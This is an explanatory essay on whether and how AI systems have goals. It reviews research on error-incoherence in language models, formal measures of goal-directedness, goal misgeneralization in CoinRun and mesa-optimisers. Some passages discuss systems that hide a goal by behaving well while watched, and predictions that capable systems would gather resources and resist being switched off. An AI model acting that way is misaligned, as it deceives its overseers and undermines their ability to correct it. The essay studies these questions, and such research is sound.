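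The same commenter imagined a class of schoolchildren playing a stock-market game who don't care about getting rich and just want to make the prices spell out their favourite silly numbers. Anyone who did want money could easily profit at their expense, but the children would not be failing at anything they cared about. Someone replied that the children would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded consistently. Both are right. Markets remove traders who lose money, whatever those traders want, and this creates the kind of pressure Grace describes. But the pressure comes from the game's rule that players need money to keep playing.

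Part of this dispute was about words, since some participants use "coherence arguments" to include claims about training and others don't. They disagreed less about the likely result. The commenter who asked for the missing premise also expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks it matters for safety that nobody has proved they must. Yudkowsky may not assume anything so strong. *Foom and Doom 2*, a post on the difficulty of alignment, traced his views to an expectation that superintelligence would care only about consequences, but a commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never said all its preferences would be about future outcomes.

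Training of this kind removes only the waste that lowers the score. If a developer scores a coding system on whether its programs work, going in circles while fixing a bug lowers its score, at least when time is limited. But if the same system prefers sonnets to limericks, limericks to haiku, and haiku to sonnets, nothing in its training would penalise that cycle. We should therefore expect training to make systems more consistent at the tasks it covers and at tasks similar enough to use the same mechanisms. Experiments are needed to find out how far this consistency extends.

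### How language models fail

If systems become more coherent as they become more capable, then their remaining mistakes should look increasingly like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared this with the possibility that AI fails the way people often do, by being a mess. They asked language models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts:

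error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes follow no pattern.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100, and that each model below gives its two answers equally often.

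| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 every time | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 102 or 114 | 108 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| 98 or 106 | 102 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The first three models are equally inaccurate, but for different reasons. The last model is much more accurate than the third, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high. A model can therefore become much more accurate even as a larger share of its error is random.

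The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, real software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities the model assigned to each option. Two other versions produced similar results.

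For the software bugs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a given test in 70% of attempts, its error on that test is 0.3, which splits into a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21. Error-incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.3, or 70%. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that always fails scores 0, just as a model firmly pursuing the wrong goal would.

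The clearest result was that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models also reason longer about hard questions, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. Both groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were considerably more random. Telling a model to reason for longer instead improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

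Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at all levels of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more random on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. The models learned to predict each step from the current position, then ran on their own predictions. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they improved more at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably. The researchers take this as a sign that models may learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

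Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, made errors more consistent. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the last row of the table above, averaging groups of four answers would cut the variance from 16 to 4 and error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. Groups of sixteen would cut error-incoherence to 20%. This works for answering questions, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

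A less formal piece of evidence comes from a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, had published in 2023. One group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent ones tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey asked both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A thermostat scores higher than Google on the first question because it does only one thing, which doesn't mean that Google is bad at achieving its goals.

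### Random errors and stable goals

A forum user called RobertM soon responded in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never errs can be almost completely incoherent if its few errors are random. RobertM also thinks the optimiser experiment is weak evidence, because the small models' bias came from a lack of ability and not from a different aim.

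Two sets of replies from the paper's side conceded part of this criticism. One accepted that "coherence" was a confusing term for whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated attempts, which is what they had measured. The other said that the accompanying blog post had been hasty. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". They stood by the link between error-incoherence and reasoning length, and by the value of measuring trends. They argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total errors but don't particularly try to control how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance.

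*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length itself. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two answers, while a long chain can be made to support more. If so, longer attempts would produce more scattered answers whichever model was reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the effect may be a property of the question. The correlation between length and scatter would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about the models.

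Even if the finding holds up, random errors on set tasks don't show that a system lacks a goal. A chess player can lose ten games through ten different blunders while trying to win every one. Nor do consistent errors show that a system has a goal. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time without aiming at anything. One commenter on RobertM's post also points out that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so a perfect player could look incoherent by this measure.

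The researchers also chose the tests' correct answers in advance. A system with a hidden goal would show extra bias only on questions where that goal called for a different answer, and a science quiz is unlikely to include many. RobertM worries in particular about a system that behaves well while people are watching. The authors replied that a deceptive system would count as biased because it would reliably bring about something its makers didn't want. This is true once the system acts on its goal, but a test can detect the bias only if it gives the system an opportunity to act.

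David Johnston offered a partial defence in the same discussion. A system with great general ability and the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal and take it, so its failures would repeat. If it picked a new goal at random each day, it would keep undoing its own work. Mostly random failures are therefore some evidence against a powerful system with a fixed wrong goal. Johnston considers this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right to me for experiments on 2025 models answering set questions.

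The paper leaves room for one kind of persistent wrong goal. It divides bias into two parts: the difference between what a system does and what its training rewarded, and the difference between what its training rewarded and what its makers wanted. It predicts that variance and the first kind of bias will shrink as systems improve. More capability does not correct a badly chosen reward, so the paper raises the concern that, where the reward is wrong, the second kind of bias would come to account for most of the error.

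## When does attributing a goal help to predict a system?

Attributing a goal to a system helps when it lets us predict the system more accurately, or with less effort, than a description of how the system works. People who play against a chess program can rarely follow its code, but they can safely predict that it will capture an undefended queen, because that helps it win. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't improve predictions of its fall. This test is stricter than asking whether some utility function fits a system's behaviour, since one always does. Researchers have developed several measures based on the test, which give sensible results in small artificial worlds. But all of them depend on the observer's choices, and a goal that fits everything a system has done so far may fail to predict its behaviour once circumstances change.

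### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what we know about its make-up. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as we do when we set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. To predict a chess computer's next move, we would have to follow currents through its circuits from the physical stance or work through its program from the design stance, but from the intentional stance we only need to find a good move.

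Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about someone's insides that an observer may guess correctly. On the other, it is more like having style, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett accepts part of each view. Suppose someone overhears a man promise on the phone to be home within the hour with a bottle of wine. The listener predicts that a car will soon pull up and someone will get out with a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the path of every atom would make the same prediction, but would find the listener's success miraculous. Such patterns persist through physical variations that might as well be random, Dennett says in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. The man may take a different road because of traffic, but he still arrives. The pattern is real, although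 only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires will notice it.

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, and to say that it closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" that it is colder. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett set a higher standard, that a goal should unite behaviours that no single mechanism unites. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and one chemical process is unlikely to cause all of these behaviours and no others. In a thermostat, one simple mechanism explains everything that the goal would explain.

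### The length of a description

Ronny Fernandez, who had replied to Rohin Shah's argument about the twitching robot, suggested a more exact test. It compares the shortest program that predicts a system's behaviour by modelling it as the pursuit of a goal with the shortest program that predicts the behaviour in some other way. By this test, the behaviour is goal-directed if the goal-based program is shorter.

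Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 1,000 junctions, each with four exits, and always takes the shortest route to depot X. A table of the exit it takes at each junction needs 2 bits per junction, or 2,000 bits. Someone who already has a map of the building could use a route-finding program instead. If that program takes 500 bits and naming the depot takes another 10, describing the robot by its goal saves about 1,500 bits. The program also makes a prediction for when a corridor is closed, which the table does not.

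The twitching robot fails this test. A program can predict the robot's movements by printing a list of them. A program that models the robot as a maximiser needs the same list plus a way to find the best action, so it is longer and predicts no better.

A program's length depends on the programming language. Fernandez points out that changing the language can only shift the comparison by a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. But for a short record of behaviour, that amount may be large enough to reverse the result.

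### Agents and devices

No general method exists for finding the shortest program that fits a record of behaviour, so a practical test has to compare more limited sets of descriptions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" chooses actions that bring it closer to a goal. They give the two equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

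P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over all the descriptions of that kind. So if a set of descriptions could have fitted almost anything, the fact that it fits what happened is only weak evidence for it.

The test used a marker moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which makes about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent had one of only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and took the best route to its balloon apart from occasional mistakes.

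A marker that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, by odds of more than 200 million to 1. A marker that followed the walls was also classified as a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted its path better than the goal of avoiding walls did. A marker that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent, by about 940 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away. It was still classified as an agent, by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions explained its path poorly.

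The result can depend on which agents the test allows. One marker headed for the magenta balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. It was clearly an agent if agents can occasionally change goals, but the device description fits better if every agent has to keep one goal. The test also compares the two kinds of description only with each other. It assigned a 92% probability that a marker moving at random for 100 steps was a device, but giving each of the four directions an equal chance would have predicted the moves better than either description.

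A system doesn't have to plan to count as an agent in this sense. One part of the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description. The shorter description doesn't establish whether anything inside the system represents winning.

Agents are harder to distinguish from devices if a device can be any program. A program that contains a planner and a goal is then also a device, so describing a system as an agent can shorten its description by at most roughly the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for the time they take to run. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty for agents to compensate. They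 accept that the resulting probability is subjective, because it depends on the observer's initial assumptions.

### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than pure chance does. In their main example, a mouse in the middle of a grid knows whether a piece of cheese is to its left or right. The utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

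A perfect maximiser would go to the cheese every time, but a model that predicts this with certainty fails completely as soon as the mouse makes one mistake. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole range of imperfect maximisers. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call their measure "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG. The most random policy is a good choice because it assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

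probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β measures how rational the model is. If β is 0, the model chooses at random. Higher values make it take the best action more reliably, and negative values make it favour the worst one.

MEG is the score of whichever of these models predicts the real system best. If π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the model and n is the number of available actions, then

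MEG = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(action) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over what the real system does. Each term compares the probability the model gave the chosen action with the probability a random guess would have given it. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model does the same, which requires β to be about 0.69. Whenever the mouse goes to the cheese, the model beats a coin flip by log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.68 bits. Whenever it goes the other way, the model does worse than a coin flip by 1.32 bits. On average, the model gains

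0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues give this figure as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 of their units, so dividing 0.19 by 0.69 gives 0.28 bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always goes to it, since neither is likely to behave that way by chance. Anyone who finds this odd could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

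The score is best understood as an amount of evidence. Ten decisions like the one above add up to 2.8 bits, so going to the cheese eight times out of ten is about seven times as likely under the model as under coin flipping. Multiplying the utility function by a constant makes no difference, because a smaller β cancels it out. A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

For a long series of decisions, an algorithm has to search for the best β. It picks a starting value and works backwards from the final step to calculate what the model would do in each state. It then compares the model's average utility with the real system's. If the real system's is higher, the algorithm raises β, and if it is lower, the algorithm lowers β. The mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that went to the cheese 90% of the time would average 0.8, so its β would be too high.

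If the system's goal is unknown, the algorithm can adjust the utility function at the same time. It may not find the best one, so its answer is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid where the wind can blow the player towards a cliff. As they made the player's moves more random, its score fell towards 0. They also enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy for each target. The score for the stated goal fell as the target grew, because larger targets are easier to hit by accident. But the score stayed high when the algorithm could choose the utility function. It found that the player was also achieving a narrower goal, reaching the nearest target squares, which provided stronger evidence. The highest-scoring goal can therefore differ from the one the designers specified.

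MEG excludes trivial utility functions like Shah's only if the observer chooses suitable variables. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little. If the observer leaves out what the system is aiming at, the score may be far too low. The score may also be low because the system lacks the ability to reach its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to avoid mistaking inability for a lack of goal-directedness by testing ability first. Two policies that differ only in their first move can also have very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

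Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid searching for a particular goal. They ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a random reward than from choosing a policy at random:

G(policy) = P(policy | random reward) ÷ P(policy | random choice)

Suppose a robot can be in either of two places, A and B, and can stay or move in each. It has four possible policies, so a random choice picks each with probability 1/4. If we instead give each place a random reward, the best policy is to go to the place with the higher reward and stay there. "Go to A and stay" and "go to B and stay" are each best with probability 1/2, which is twice 1/4, so G is 2 for both. G is 0 for always staying put and for always moving, because neither is the best policy for any pair of unequal rewards.

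In larger worlds there are too many possible rewards to consider, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which of the two sources a policy came from. If it gives a policy a 2/3 chance of having come from a random reward, G is (2/3) ÷ (1/3), or 2. In another version, only a few states carry any reward, on the theory that earning such rewards takes foresight. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small worlds and found that the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. Policies that moved more often tended to get higher scores.

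They also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems. Some versions received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one or ten tokens per problem. A classifier could mostly tell the versions apart by their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. But this shows only that the classifier could recognise how a model was trained. The experiment didn't test the further assumption that sparser feedback makes a language model more goal-directed.

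### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

A high score for one goal doesn't rule out the others. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a "planner". The planner turns the rewards into actions and includes any mistakes and biases. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the policy whatever the rewards are.

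The same behaviour can fit several explanations of what a system wants. Take a chess player who usually wins but blunders when short of time. We would naturally say that the player wants to win and plans well except under time pressure. But the same moves could come from a player who wants nothing and follows fixed habits, or from one who values each move for its own sake, as in Shah's recipe. They could even come from a player who wants to lose, but is so bad at losing that they choose exactly the moves of someone who wants to win.

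Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the player's moves. The one about habits contains little else, so it is about as simple as possible. The explanation that the player wants to lose adds only two minus signs to the natural one, one for the goal and one for the planner, so it is hardly more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we also need assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

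This ambiguity affects predictions only if the planner changes. A player who wants to win and a player who wants to lose but is hopeless at it make the same moves in every position, including positions nobody has seen before. But if a coach removed all the player's mistakes and left the goal alone, the first player would win more often and the second would start to lose. Forecasts about much more capable AI often assume this kind of change, with the same goal and better planning, so they depend on which explanation is right.

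We can often guess an animal's goals, because nearly all animals want food, safety and mates. We can then infer its beliefs from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so we can infer much less about either from its actions.

Training can fail to determine a system's goal, even when the system is clearly competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" predicted the same behaviour. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past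 the coin to the end of the level. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably.

Several descriptions still fitted the agent's behaviour. It might have been heading right, or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and further experiments favoured heading right. It also missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it wasn't entirely ignoring the coin. In another experiment, the team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although its training hadn't distinguished between looking for lines and looking for yellow things.

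Langosco and colleagues used the comparison between agents and devices to define this kind of failure, in which the system earns little reward in the new setting but still behaves more like an agent than a device. To find plausible goals for their agents, they had to change the environment and watch what happened, since more observations of the original levels would not have helped.

Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict its behaviour if we don't know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about a system in a new setting. They assume that the observer can see the system's utility, that the system maximises it, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

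One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to help as many patients as possible. In its original setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half. For the other 60%, each treatment works a third of the time. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure.

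The data don't show how the other 60% will respond to the treatments once they are on the new drug. The system could believe that treatment 1 will now work for 80% of all patients and treatment 0 for 20%, or that treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Both sets of beliefs fit everything anyone has observed, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

Treatment 1 works for 40% of all patients and treatment 0 for 20%, counting only successes among those who had good blood pressure all along, so treatment 1 has a known advantage of 20 percentage points. The patients whose situation has changed make up the other 60%, and they could move that figure by up to 60 points either way. In a simple case like this, the observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's known advantage exceeds the share of patients whose situation has changed. If 90% of patients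 had started with good blood pressure, treatment 1's known advantage would have been 45 points, and the remaining 10% could not have reversed it.

Bellot and colleagues prove a more general version of this condition. Watching the system in several settings makes its choices easier to predict. If the system knows that something relevant has changed, but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any choice. If the system has learned to pursue something that is only correlated with the utility the observer measured, the observer needs to know how closely the two are related.

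### Does the observer's choice of frame make goals useless?

The observer chooses which variables to measure, which goals to consider and which mechanical explanations to compare them with. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that these choices are unavoidable. They start by defining an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

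Each condition requires a choice. If a person is holding a stick, we can draw the boundary to include or exclude the stick. Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which causes we include in our model. We also have to choose which goals count, since we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, we have to decide whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adjusting its behaviour. Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one.

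*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals and beliefs as an optional way of describing a process, not as intrinsic properties of the process. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether algorithms could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

A description can depend on a frame and still be useful. The speed of a car depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the road gets the same answer and can predict when the car will arrive. Similarly, people who agree on the mouse's options and on what counts as getting the cheese will all calculate 0.28 bits. People who prefer different frames can write down their predictions for the next hundred trials and see whose are better. Attributing a goal to the rock would do badly on this test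 because it would add nothing to what physics already predicts. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could be a way to choose between frames. The analogy with speed is imperfect, though, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of its examples, a mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every action is then equally good, so pursuing the goal looks the same as wandering at random. But MEG gives a score of 0 in both cases, which is reasonable for a measure of evidence, because an experiment without cheese can't show whether a mouse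 wants any.

It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that satisfies its hunger, and it might want it now or later. An experimenter can test many of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for other food or making the mouse wait. If two descriptions of the goal always predict the same behaviour, we can use either one. But there will always be more distinctions to test, and a real environment contains far more of them than a grid does.

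The computer scientist John McCarthy had already discussed this kind of objection in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). McCarthy thought that concepts such as belief make sense only within approximate theories. He thought that insisting on a definition that gives an answer in every conceivable situation would destroy a concept that works well in ordinary ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most serious practical objection is about systems that interact. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. The number of calculations needed to find the best strategy grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and without knowing that strategy it is hard to say how closely a mouse is following it. Companies and AI systems also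 deal with others who respond to what they do, so exact scores may be impractical to calculate for them.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can still be useful, as long as people state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe how AI systems act in realistic simulations. That seems sensible, but simulations can't cover every situation. To predict what a system will do in the others, we still need a description of it that extends to new cases, and a goal is one candidate.

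People may also predict a system best by attributing a goal to it only because they know little about it. In Fernandez's second version of the test, a system seems goal-directed to you if you can predict it best by modelling it as a maximiser. Shah replied that many people have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez expects that maximiser models will be our best models of most systems more intelligent than we are, and that such systems will usually gather resources and try to survive.

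That conclusion requires a model that is accurate in situations where the system could gather resources or avoid being switched off. Outperforming the other available models is not enough. "It runs to the right" predicts the CoinRun agent's play very well, but the game gives the agent no way to stop anyone from switching it off, so watching it play would not reveal whether it would try.

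## Must a system represent its goal in order to have one?

A system such as a thermostat can reliably bring about a result without representing that result. But a system that represents the result and chooses actions by predicting what they will lead to can often find another way when the usual one stops working. Forecasts about advanced AI rely heavily on this ability, so some researchers define goals by a system's inner workings rather than its behaviour. Experimenters have found roughly this kind of mechanism in small networks trained on a puzzle, and weaker signs of it in a language model.

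### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition of an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, most image classifiers don't optimise anything themselves, although training optimised them to make few errors.

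Training is a search through possible settings of a network, and it could produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimiser". Its internal objective may differ from the one it was trained on. A system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things instead, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level.

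An optimiser works out its behaviour from its internal objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect its behaviour in new circumstances to be predictable from that objective. But they acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

It is also hard to say what counts as "explicitly represented". Richard Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. Ngo adds that the definition groups a person making plans with a procedure that makes one small improvement after another.

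Ngo prefers a list of six features, each of which a system can have to different degrees. A goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world (self-awareness). It considers many courses of action, including long ones (planning), and judges them by their outcomes (consequentialism), including distant and long-term ones (scale). It is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best (coherence) and changes the plan when circumstances change (flexibility).

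A calculator has none of these features, while a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little consequentialism. The list is useful because different predictions depend on different features. For example, a system that plans well but considers only the next five minutes has little reason to gather resources for the next decade. A system whose world model leaves out the system itself cannot predict that being switched off would interfere with its plans.

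### What if actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that each feature on Ngo's list leaves room for interpretation. It proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently, a criterion that experimenters can test. For example, a company would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

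In one of their examples, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing left now gives the 70% chance, because the mouse will usually slide to the right. A mouse that wants cheese should switch sides once it has had enough trials to notice the change.

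A further test shows whether the mouse values being on the right for its own sake. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adjusts its choice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Experimenters can thus identify an instrumental goal without looking inside the mouse. But if they record the mouse's position and leave out the cheese, the position will look like the final goal. The procedure can also mistake two agents with the same goal for one, such as a person and a robot assistant that serves the same ends.

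A thermostat fails this test. Suppose an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature drops below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on and, because the room only gets colder, leaves it on. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about systems trained by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but once the policy is fixed, it generally won't adapt by itself.

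The table of noughts-and-crosses moves copied from a look-ahead program also fails. Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, imagines reversing the rules so that three in a row loses. A look-ahead program that reads the rules before it plays is still unbeatable, but the table still gives the moves that were good under the old rules, so it loses to any sensible opponent. In reply to a comment on the post, Shah agrees that some goal was involved in choosing the table's moves, but says the goal need not be inside the AI system.

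The look-ahead program's success depends on exactly what its objective is. If the programmer had given three in a row a score of 1 whatever the rules, the program would search just as thoroughly after the reversal but would steer towards defeat. It would still have a goal, but that goal would be to get three in a row, which meant winning only under the old rules.

### A robot that shoots at blue

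Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot with a simple program. It rolls forward, sweeps the scene with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the amount of blue passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say it was trying to rid the world of blue objects. But when it meets a grey projector producing a blue hologram, it shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot starts shooting yellow things, without resisting the change or trying to compensate for it.

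Alexander then adds a module with human-level intelligence that learns about the robot by watching what it does. The module could understand holograms perfectly and be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow, but the robot would carry on as before. Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its makers may have wanted to destroy an enemy in blue uniforms, but they didn't put that goal into the program.

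There is reason to doubt that the robot has a goal, because nothing in its program depends on whether shooting reduces the amount of blue. If the laser painted its targets blue, the robot would go on firing. Our being able to read the program is not itself a reason for doubt, since anything with a goal must work by some mechanism.

One commenter suggests a second robot that behaves the same way but does have a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, gives blue cells negative utility, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. It chooses actions by their predicted results, yet it also shoots at the hologram for ever, because it never learns that its prediction is wrong. The commenter asks what this robot really wants, given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. Another commenter suggests that it wants fewer blue cells in its model, which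 may not correspond to any coherent goal in the real world. Representing a goal therefore makes a system adaptable only if its world model is accurate enough or it can correct the model when its predictions fail.

### Goals that no single part represents

We can also predict some systems well by attributing a goal that they don't represent. Daniel Dennett describes how the designer of one chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but no line of code specified that the queen should come out early, and the habit resulted from other parts of the program working together. Under Dennett's intentional stance, we can say that the program "wants" its queen out, but this is not an objective of the program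 by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

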